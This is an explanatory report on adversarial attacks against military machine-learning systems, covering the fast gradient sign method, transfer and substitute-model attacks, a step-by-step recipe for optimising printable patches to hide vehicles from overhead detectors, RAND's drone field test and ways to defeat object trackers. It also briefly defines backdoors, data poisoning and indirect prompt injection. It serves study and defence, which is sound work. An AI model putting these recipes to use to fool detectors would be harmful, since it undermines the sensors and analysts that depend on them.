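# Spoofing and Hacking Military AI with Adversarial Inputs

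## What adversarial examples are and how an enemy can reach a military AI system

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a radar image or a piece of text. Armed forces use these models to find targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and draft plans, so an enemy has good reason to look for such inputs. According to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, more than 100,000 people use Maven, the US military's software for analyzing data and picking out targets.

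*Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017), a talk at a US Army Research Office workshop, starts its timeline of the research with a 2004 paper on fooling e-mail spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently fooled neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, and Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping one of the groups write up its results.

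This report takes its definition of adversarial examples from OpenAI's post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (24 February 2017), by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark, who compare them to optical illusions for machines. In their first example, an attacker adds a faint, specially computed pattern to a photograph of a panda. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although it looks the same as the original to a person.

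The panda attack altered a digital file, but an enemy can seldom alter the picture inside a drone. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether altered pictures could still fool a classifier when seen through a camera. They printed altered and unaltered pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the photographs to the Inception v3 classifier. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. With a simple one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, Inception correctly labeled 36.4% of the photographs of altered pictures, compared with 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered ones. In a separate demonstration, a phone app running a different model labeled a printed picture of a washer as a safe.

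Attacks refined over many small steps worked better than simpler ones on digital images but worse on photographs of printed images. The strongest of them cut Inception's accuracy to 1.0% on the digital images but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Printing and photographing the images destroyed most of the finest patterns but spared more of the coarse ones. This loss of fine detail is relevant to attacks on a camera a kilometer overhead.

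The post raised the altered stop sign, which a self-driving car takes for a yield sign, only as a possibility. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports that a classifier labelled a stop sign as a yield sign after the researchers changed the digital picture. The paper, one of whose authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, suggests that stickers or paint on a real sign could conceivably do the same. Another group soon misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers on real signs, according to the catalogue of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

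The post also covers models that choose actions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents with three different learning algorithms to play four Atari games, then altered the frames the agents received. In many cases, an agent's score fell by half or more after a change of at most a thousandth of the pixel range, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. Changing a few pixels by a lot did even more damage. In Pong, the best attack of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

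### How an attacker finds the pattern

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel in color. A classifier passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each possible class, and it reports the class with the highest score. Training sets the multipliers in this arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the scores fit a large collection of labeled pictures. The finished model divides all possible pictures into regions, one per class. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, point out that the learned borders between regions only approximate the true ones. An attacker looks for a picture that falls between a true border and the learned one, so that the model puts it in the wrong class.

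An attacker can use the gradient to work out how to change a picture. For each number in the picture, the gradient measures how fast the model's output rises or falls when that number increases slightly. In OpenAI's example, an attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, works out which direction of change raises the probability of "cat", and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

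x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, y the correct label and θ the model's weights. J is the loss, the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, with one entry per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, an operation that training also uses. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can hold.

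The reason such a small step works is easiest to see in a model with a single layer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by its weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "no tank". The weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.1, and a certain picture of a tank scores +0.5. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier reports no tank.

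In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change to any single input, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs. The effect on the score therefore grows with n even though ε stays the same. The same attack would move the score by only 0.01 with ten inputs, but a modest color photograph has more than 100,000 inputs.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each input is raised or lowered at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the typical net effect is about 0.03, compared with 1.0 for the attack. The attack works because the attacker uses the gradient to choose changes that all push the score in the same direction.

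Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. At that strength the gray speckle is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A defense that discards only the answers a model is unsure about would therefore miss many of these attacks.

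Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, so the gradient plays the same role as the weights in the example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of this assumption. In that test, the attack direction crossed many separate linear pieces of the network's function, and more of them than random directions did, which counts against the explanation. The error rates caused by the attack are the same whether or not the explanation is correct. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model and a rough guide for a deep one.

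### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the target model, and a black-box attack with no knowledge of its internals. NIST adds a gray-box range between them, which includes, for example, an attacker who knows a network's layout but not its weights. An enemy who captured a drone intact and read out its software would be close to the white-box end, while one who only saw the drone pass overhead would be at the black-box end.

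Even that enemy may succeed, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an attack designed on one model also works against another. Suppose a second tank classifier, which the attacker has never seen, also has 1,000 weights of size 0.1. It learned from different pictures of the same sort of tanks, so 800 of its weights have the same sign as their counterparts in the first model, and 200 have the opposite sign. The pattern computed on the first model now takes 0.8 off the second model's score and adds 0.2 back, so a picture that scored +0.5 falls by 0.6 to −0.1. If only 700 signs had agreed, the score would have fallen by 0.4 to +0.1, and the attack would have failed.

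Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a similar explanation. They argued that an attack only has to point roughly along the other model's gradient, and that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. As evidence, they showed that different models often give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread the same altered digit, their answers matched 84.6% of the time.

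An attacker who can query the target can train a substitute model to imitate it, which can work better than using a model that merely resembles it. Papernot and colleagues started with a handful of pictures, such as ten of each digit, used the target to label them, and trained a substitute on those labels. They then used the substitute's gradient to alter the pictures in the directions that changed its output most, labeled the new pictures with the target, and trained the substitute again. After a few rounds, they computed adversarial examples on the substitute and submitted them to the target. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) reached 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, with only 800 queries to the target.

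Anyone with an account could query those services. An enemy normally can't query a military detector in the field, so it has to train a substitute model on its own pictures. Goodfellow (2018) concedes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker in this position relies somewhat on luck. The success rate varies widely with the models involved. In the tests on handwritten digits that Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot tabulate, examples made on one deep neural network fooled another 38.27% of the time, and examples made on a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, fooled a deep network 0.82% of the time. For some pairs of simpler models, the rate passed 90%.

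An attack is more likely to work on the target if it is designed against several stand-ins at once. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which pictures built to fool four image classifiers cut the accuracy of a fifth, not used in the design, to 6% or less. The changes to the pictures were fairly strong, typically about 17 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Huang and colleagues found that attacks on the game-playing agents did less harm the less the attacker knew about the target, but for most games they still did significant harm when the attacker did not even know the learning algorithm.

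### Whether the change must be small

The term "adversarial example" first meant a picture with an invisible change, like the panda. Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that the usage had evolved since he coined the term, that no definition was standard, and that he preferred the one from the 2017 post. Under that definition, an attacker doesn't have to start with a clean picture and alter it slightly. A model's output is an error if it differs from the truth, and human perception is only a substitute for the truth, since people fall for illusions too. An input designed to fool a model is still an adversarial example when the model gets it right; otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

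Goodfellow's own example is a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model tagged it only as "material", while his family could tell it was fruit and guessed apple. Without altering any pixels, Goodfellow had looked for an unusual setting that would make the model fail. The one he found was out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, with Goodfellow again among the authors, drew the consequence for security. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

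- The most constrained must make a change that no human can detect.
- Others may change a given picture visibly, as long as its content survives.
- Others may present anything that looks unsuspicious.
- Others may present anything that carries a certain payload, as a spammer's message must carry the advertisement.
- The freest may present anything at all.

Researchers looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to follow the strictest rule on altering inputs, and could not find a convincing one. They compared a stop sign bearing carefully computed markings with one that somebody had knocked over. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats the model every time.

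A tank crew has roughly the same freedom as the spammer, since the vehicle must still drive and shoot but may otherwise look like anything. Crude battlefield tricks therefore count as adversarial examples if someone designed them to make a model err. A net hung to defeat a drone's detector qualifies even if it fails, but the same net hung to hide the tank from a pilot does not, even if it also confuses a detector. Because the label depends on intent, which armies rarely publish, an outsider often cannot tell from a photograph of a strangely decorated vehicle whether the decoration is an adversarial example.

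NIST describes adversarial examples more narrowly, as similar to the original sample, which would exclude many battlefield tricks. But the cases NIST collects from outside the laboratory support a broader definition. One study looked at 4,600 web-page samples that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using gradients. The broad definition fits what attackers do when they have a practical aim and a limited budget, as they do in war.

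The definition is also limited to inputs that reach a trained model. Goodfellow treats tampering with the training data, and copying a model by querying it, as separate kinds of attack. Forging a satellite-navigation signal may also fall outside the definition, because the receiver that computes its position from the signal may contain no learned model. An enemy could use any of these attacks to make a drone fail, so defenders have to watch for all of them.

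### Four ways in

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe a driverless car as a chain that runs from a traffic sign through a camera, image preparation and a model to the brakes. A military chain is similar but has people near the end. For example, a drone's camera records a tank by a tree line, and a radio link carries the video to a computer. There an object detector, a model that locates and labels objects in an image, draws a box around the tank and writes "tank" beside it. An analyst looks at the box, and a commander decides whether to fire.

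The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a program called SABER that tests such chains by attacking them. In March 2025, its manager, the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, drew a fuller version of the chain for prospective contractors. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, numbers eight points where an enemy can interfere. Most of them fall under three routes of attack, and a fourth has since emerged with language models.

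| Way in | What the enemy touches | Points in Bastian's diagram | What the enemy needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the scene | The target or its surroundings, with paint, nets, decoys or an adversarial patch (a pattern computed to make a model misread the scene) | 8 | Access to the ground or to its own equipment |
| Forging the signal | The sensor, or the data on the way from sensor to model | 2, 3, 6 | A transmitter, or a foothold in the data link |
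| Altering the model or its data | Training pictures, labels or weights | 1, 4, 5 | Access to a database or a supplier, or to places where the other side collects training pictures |
| Planting hostile text | Documents, messages or web pages that a language model reads | none | A way to get text into that material |

Point 7, probing a system to extract information about its model, does no damage by itself, but it gives a black-box attacker some of the knowledge a white-box attacker has. Point 8 covers backdoor triggers as well as patches. A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted in a model and set off by a chosen trigger, so this attack combines two routes, first corrupting the model and later putting the trigger in front of the sensor. Point 1 is the slow version of changing the scene. The enemy poisons the other side's training data without breaking into a system, by arranging what its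 cameras will record and waiting for those recordings to be used in training.

Forging the signal is the main part of what soldiers call spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or model false data that it processes as real. Hostile text has no number in Bastian's diagram because SABER tests models that classify sensor data. NIST lists it as indirect prompt injection, which means placing hostile instructions in material that a language model will read.

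Whichever route the enemy takes, the aim is to make the detector either miss a real target (a false negative), as camouflage does, or report a target that isn't there (a false positive), as a decoy does. A defender cannot easily guard against both with the same adjustment. In the worked example, the altered tank scored −0.5, below the cutoff of zero. The defender could lower the cutoff to −0.6 and detect the tank again, but the detector would then also report every barn and truck that scores between −0.6 and zero. Each of those reports could lead to a wasted missile or the deaths of the people in a truck.

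Hiding a change from people still has some value because a person near the end of the chain may notice it. An analyst who sees an obvious tank in the video with no box around it can overrule the detector. An enemy who fears this must either hide the change from people as well or use a disguise that fools both the analyst and the detector. Gilmer and colleagues expected a sensible attacker at a guarded checkpoint to use such a disguise, and they note that camouflage has always worked on people. An analyst also needs time to check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that warning from a hearing in Washington in September 2026. A second source to compare helps too. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems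 that the military used to analyze data. That probably saves a great deal of work, but it may also leave an analyst with fewer independent tools for testing a doubtful answer.

How well these attacks work in the field is much less certain than laboratory figures suggest. DARPA's *SABER* page says that they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that researchers usually test them under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. In a DARPA statement, Bastian added that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine several of them. SABER plans to send a red team, a group that plays the enemy, against a driverless ground vehicle and then a drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the team will receive differing amounts of information about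 its targets, to measure how much that knowledge helps, and that it must deal with several sensors at once.

The program's score for the red team takes in more than the damage done:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the share of normal performance that the target keeps under attack. For the ground vehicle, this is its average speed with the attack divided by its average speed without it. T and C are the time and money that the attack took to produce, on normalized scales, and the θ terms are weights that add up to one. Lower values of P, T and C all raise R, so an attack that soldiers can improvise in an hour from materials at hand may score higher than a subtler one that took a laboratory months to develop.

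## Printed patches against a drone camera: RAND's Jeep experiment

The office of the US secretary of defense paid the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, to study whether an enemy could use adversarial attacks in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They finished the research in August 2021. Their main evidence on cameras comes from an experiment with printed patches, a Jeep and a drone. The same team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), gives a harsher assessment of the patches' performance.

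The team based its analysis on an imagined near-future conflict in which Blue, the US side, is looking for a valuable object belonging to Red, the enemy. Blue collects more sensor data than its analysts can look at, so AI systems search it first and people check only what the software flags. Blue also has radar and radio intercepts to compare with its camera images.

Red can hide the object or overwhelm Blue's analysts with decoys. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, because time and money were short and their sponsor preferred it. They also left out attacks in which Red breaks into Blue's network and alters the images, since an intruder with that much access could do more harm in other ways. Their conclusion about risk therefore doesn't cover decoys or break-ins. In the scenario they studied, Red has to change the object or its surroundings with something like paint or a printed patch.

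### How much the attacker's knowledge is worth

Before going to the desert, the team tested on a computer how much Red gains from knowing Blue's model. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labeled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much Red knew. When Red lacked the weights, it trained a substitute model and relied on attacks against that model also working on Blue's. When Red did not know the design of Blue's network, it guessed the design incorrectly.

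| What Red knew | Blue's accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network design only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, since the ten classes are equally common. The black-box attack reduced Blue's accuracy to 18%, and complete knowledge allowed Red to lower it by only 10 more points. The team also blurred the pictures that the black-box attacker used for training, to imitate an enemy with a different camera, but Blue's accuracy rose only to 20%.

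These figures probably overstate how well a black-box attacker would do in practice. Red could alter every pixel of a digital file, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that Red's substitute model closely resembled Blue's because the CIFAR-10 pictures are so uniform. They recommended that the Pentagon repeat the test on the models it uses.

They also tried two protections, and both had drawbacks. In the first, Blue splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. If Red steals the model in use, Blue swaps in another, and Red's white-box attack becomes a black-box one. But a model trained on a third of the data is weaker. Under the same black-box attack, such models scored 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The protection therefore makes sense only if Blue thinks theft is likely.

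In the second, Blue scrambles each picture in a secret way before classifying it, for example by shuffling the pixels. This made Red's attacks much less effective, however much Red knew about the model. But Blue's own accuracy fell by 20%, because image classifiers rely on local patterns such as edges, which shuffling destroys. Zhang and colleagues still advised the Pentagon to keep its weights and training data secret, though they conceded in a note that secrecy had helped Blue little in their experiment.

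### How to compute a patch

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, a patch changes only the pixels in one area, but it can change them as much as the attacker likes. It also has to work in photos that have not been taken yet, from heights and angles the attacker does not control.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, computed patches to hide cars from a camera overhead. Their target was YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. For each box that it considers drawing, YOLOv3 computes an objectness score from 0 to 1, which measures its confidence that the box contains an object. The procedure runs as follows:

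1. Fill the patch with random colors.
2. Take an overhead photograph and paste the patch onto each car in it. Vary the size of the patch at random, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, and change its brightness and contrast slightly.
3. Run the detector and find the highest objectness score in the picture.
4. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the colors of the patch, and shift the colors in the direction that lowers the score.
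5. Repeat with other photographs and other random changes, leaving the detector's weights alone.

The attacker is looking for the patch P that makes this number as small as possible:

L(P) = average over views of [highest objectness score] + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Researchers call the averaging over random views "expectation over transformation". A color change that helps in one view but hurts in another gains little on average, so the procedure keeps the changes that help in most views.

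The other two terms prepare the patch for printing. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distances between each pixel's color and the nearest color a printer can produce. Without this penalty, the pattern might depend on a bright green that prints dull. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. It penalizes fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur away. The weights δ and γ set how much each penalty counts.

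The smoothness penalty matters a good deal. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used the same formula to compute strips that lie on the ground around a car, and tested them on digital pictures. With γ at zero, the strips lowered the cars' objectness scores by an average of 33%. The reduction rose to 81% with γ at 1, then fell to 47% with γ at 40 because the strips had become almost a single color. Strips of random colors lowered the scores by 21%, so part of the effect came from putting anything beside the car.

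RAND's patches differed from this recipe in ways that affected the field test. The team used a method by Lee and Kolter, which raises the detector's entire training loss instead of lowering its objectness scores. That loss also counts wrong labels and badly placed boxes, so a patch can raise it by filling the picture with false detections while the real object stays visible to the detector. The team kept the colors within the range of an ordinary image file but did not penalize unprintable ones. They trained only one of the eight patches over random changes of size, and used no random transformations for the other seven.

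### The Jeep on the computer and in the desert

The detectors were three versions of Faster R-CNN, a well-known design. The team had further trained one on satellite images, one on photographs from aircraft, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. None had a "Jeep" class, but without patches all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, sometimes with the wrong label. The satellite version often labeled it a building.

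The team first pasted the patches into digital test pictures. Hartnett and colleagues give two scores for each detector, both running from 0 to 1. Precision falls when the detector draws false boxes or misses real objects. Recall counts only how many of the real objects it finds. These are the results for the larger patches, with precision first:

| Detector trained on | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
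| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Photographs from aircraft | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero for all three models, which is true of precision. But Red wants to hide, and the patch clearly made vehicles disappear only against the detector trained on photographs from aircraft. The satellite detector found almost no vehicles even before the attack. The Humvee detector still found the Humvee almost as often as before, but its precision collapsed because it also drew many false boxes. The recall score counts even boxes in which the detector has little confidence, so an operator who kept only the most confident ones might have missed the Humvee anyway.

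For the field test, the team took a Jeep Wrangler to a property in Kern County, California, with cabins, Joshua trees and bright sun. A professional photographer flew a drone behind the Jeep and recorded 22 video sequences, most of them from 400 feet and some while climbing or descending. The main patches were 4-foot squares of matte paper. The team attached patches to the Jeep and laid some on the ground along its route.

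The two publications describe the outcome differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches interfered with the detectors up to about 100 feet, and above that the camera could no longer make out the pattern clearly. In their example from 100 feet, the detectors took the Jeep for two objects. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that they could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The two accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep in two does not count as success, and it would not help someone hide a Jeep, because an analyst would still see two boxes marking it.

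The team checked whether they had made a mistake. The detectors drew false boxes on the printed patches in close-up phone photos, but drew none on a picture of a white wall. The team also pasted a patch digitally into a desert picture, and it worked there too. The printing and the desert background were therefore not enough to explain the failure, which left size and lighting as the most likely causes.

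In digital images, these patches made the detector draw false boxes on them and sometimes suppressed detections nearby. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledged that putting one on the Jeep made no practical sense for hiding it, since the false boxes would appear exactly where the Jeep was. They put it there so they could film the patch against many backgrounds. The experiment is good evidence that a digitally computed pattern can fail outdoors, but weaker evidence about patches designed to hide the vehicle that carries them.

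The experiment also did not compare patches with nets, paint or a tarpaulin. Zhang and colleagues argue that such ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. This is plausible, but they did not test it for cameras.

### What distance does to a pattern

A patch shrinks quickly in the image as the drone climbs. As a rough estimate, a camera that points straight down with a 70-degree horizontal field of view (a guess at a typical lens) covers a strip of ground 2 · h · tan(35°) wide from height h, or about 1.4 times the height. At 100 feet, that is 140 feet of ground. Most of RAND's footage was 1,920 pixels wide, which gives 13.7 pixels per foot, so a 3-foot patch is about 41 pixels wide. At 400 feet, it is about 10 pixels wide.

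RAND's 4-foot patches would have been about 55 pixels wide in the camera's image at 100 feet and 14 at 400. The smaller of the two digital designs was 160 pixels wide, so at 400 feet each camera pixel would have averaged the colors of more than 130 design pixels, leaving a few blurred areas of color. If the Jeep was 14 feet long, it would still have been 48 pixels long, which may be enough for a detector to recognize it.

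The patch becomes the wrong size long before its pattern blurs away. When Hartnett and colleagues shrank the patch in a working digital attack to 89.5% of its width, the attack failed completely. It also failed when they shrank the picture and left the patch alone. With the assumed camera, a 4-foot patch would be 160 pixels wide only when the drone was 34 feet up, and it would fall below 89.5% of that width at 38 feet. If the printed patch was as sensitive to size as the digital one, the drone would have passed through the working range in a moment. However, the one patch the team had trained over sizes from half to double did no better in the field, so size may not be the whole explanation.

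Du and colleagues had more success from greater heights. They put printed patches on or around real cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 meters (130 feet) up, and from a drone at 60 meters (200 feet). Without patches, the cars' objectness scores were above 0.9. With a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roof, two cars in a parking lot scored 0.32 and 0.40. A car on a side street, surrounded by printed strips, dropped from 0.91 to 0.29. An operator who ignored everything scoring below 0.5 would miss all three cars.

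Those were their best-looking examples, but the average drops were also large. Woo and Lee, who credit their table of field results to Du and colleagues, report that roof patches on the side street cut the average score to between 20% and 34% of its value without a patch. In the parking lot, the figure ranged from 21% to 75%. The ground strips were the most effective design on digital pictures, but outdoors they left scores at 43% and 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoiled the effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

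Du and colleagues had advantages that a wartime enemy would often lack. They computed each patch from photographs of the street or parking lot where they used it, taken from the same height, and matched its size in those photographs to its real size. They also knew everything about the detector. Red might manage this at a fixed site that Blue's drones always pass at the same height. RAND's test is closer to the case of a moving truck under a drone that changes height.

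Zhang and colleagues went further and argued that over real surveillance distances, Red would need patches at least as large as football fields. They compared their drone at 400 feet with an aircraft at 25,000 feet and about 250 kilometers from its target. This argument seems too strong, because an aircraft that has to recognize vehicles from far away carries a long lens, which enlarges the patch along with the vehicle. In the example above, narrowing the view from 70 degrees to 20 would make the patch look as large at 400 feet as it did at 100. Red still wouldn't know in advance how large the patch would look.

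The football-field figure fits satellite images better. Each pixel in RAND's satellite training images covers 30 centimeters of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 meters square, about the width of an American football field. The team printed the patch 4 feet wide, one-fortieth of that width, so it would cover about four by four pixels in one of these images.

If patches are this sensitive to size, Blue can exploit it. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the detector on each picture at several sizes, or keeping separate models for different scales. A patch that works at one scale would probably not work at all of them, and when the results differ, a person can check the picture.

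### A glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues had another argument against patches on moving vehicles. They calculated that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, far better than anything in their field test, Blue's detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a clever program to track it. The patch would fail in one frame out of 100, and at 30 frames a second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds.

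The figure is an average and, according to a note in their report, assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Even under that assumption, the gaps between detections vary. The detector has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the vehicle for 100 frames in a row, and about one gap in 20 would last longer than 10 seconds.

In real video, errors are likely to bunch together, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture. If the patch works in one, it will probably work in the next. RAND's results also depended on altitude, which changes over seconds or minutes. A ten-minute flight has 18,000 frames, so a 99% success rate leaves 180 in which the detector finds the vehicle. If all of them come while the drone is flying low, Blue sees the vehicle for 6 seconds and misses it for the rest of the flight.

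Isolated detections also probably wouldn't produce a track. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into a path, and it normally ignores a box that appears only once, because detectors make many brief mistakes. Jia, Lu and colleagues studied the trackers in self-driving cars in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019). With recommended settings at 30 frames a second, such a tracker starts a new path after six detections in a row and drops an existing one after 60 frames without a detection.

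With a 1% chance of detection in each frame and independent errors, six detections in a row would take about a thousand years on average, so under RAND's own assumption this tracker would almost never start following the vehicle. If it was already following the vehicle when the patch came into view, it would lose it after about 3 seconds on average. Bunched errors would help Blue, because a few seconds of continuous detection are more than enough to start a track.

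Blue could use looser rules and connect single sightings several seconds apart, which may be what Zhang and colleagues meant by a clever program. But this would produce false tracks, because a vehicle traveling at 30 miles an hour covers almost 150 feet in 3.3 seconds, and on a busy road the next box might belong to a different vehicle.

Jia and colleagues found that object tracking gives the defender some protection. An attack that only erases boxes has to succeed in more than 98% of frames to remove an object that the tracker already follows, and they knew of no attack that good. But they also found that an attacker can move the box slightly to one side for a few frames, so that the tracker follows the false motion away from the real object. On recorded driving video, altering three frames in a row was enough nearly every time, while attacks that only erased boxes succeeded at most 25%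 of the time. RAND did not try this kind of attack in its desert experiment.

### Printed decals in 2026

RAND's research is more than five years old, and the team trained each detector for only one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, September 2026) is newer, but it is mostly a simulation. Shrestha and colleagues rendered a synthetic city from above, put a 2-meter computed decal on the roofs of three vehicles (a box truck and two pickups), and tested eleven models on 2,534 views.

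The RAND researchers handled printing more carefully than the earlier studies. They printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it, and limited the decal to the colors their printer had actually produced, rather than relying on a general list of printable colors. They also compared every decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size, to separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the vehicle.

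The decals had almost no effect on object detectors. They made four detectors miss 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had found before, at most 2.6 percentage points more than the ordinary design did. The four included Faster R-CNN, the architecture in RAND's test, and the more recent YOLOv8n. The researchers had full knowledge of a third, RetinaNet, when they computed the decal, but this hardly helped.

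The decals worked better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture instead of drawing boxes. With the camera pointed almost straight down, one such model missed the vehicle in 69% of views from heights of 19 to 30 meters, 18% from 30 to 40, 7% from 40 to 50, and 4% from 50 to 63. The effects in RAND's test faded at a similar height, about 100 feet (30 meters). The similarity is partly luck, because the height at which a patch stops working depends on its size and the camera's lens. With the simulated camera, the decal was roughly 47 to 75 pixels wide in the lowest range and 23 to 28 in the highest. Tilting the camera also weakened the attack, which never worked beyond 60 degrees from vertical.

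Shrestha and colleagues also found a reason why a single patch for every vehicle and view is so weak. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures, with no limits on color, it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A single pattern for all vehicles and views erased only 6.5%, and a printable one 3%. The advantage of tailoring a patch may help explain why Du and colleagues, who fitted each patch to one place and height, did better than RAND.

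In the physical test, the researchers put printed decals on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances that made them look the way real vehicles would from a drone. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the detector found the car every time, with and without the decal. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% (at 95% confidence), which is consistent with the simulation's prediction of about 12%. The attack succeeded only once, in a photograph that corresponded to a lower height than any in the simulation.

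Shrestha and colleagues cite Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as two independent studies with similar findings. Woo and Lee's study is doubtful support, because its field results come from Du and colleagues, whose printed patches did lower detection scores for real cars. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors, and they estimate that it would take about a hundred pairs of photographs to distinguish a 12% success rate from zero.

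## Computer-designed camouflage for ships, vehicles and soldiers

RAND's patches covered a small part of a Jeep, while military camouflage usually covers the whole object. Since 2019, researchers in Norway, Germany, China and the United States have used computers to design camouflage patterns for warships, vehicles and uniforms. Many report far higher success rates than RAND did, but most of their figures come from digital pictures or model cars.

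### Frigates that pass for civilian ships

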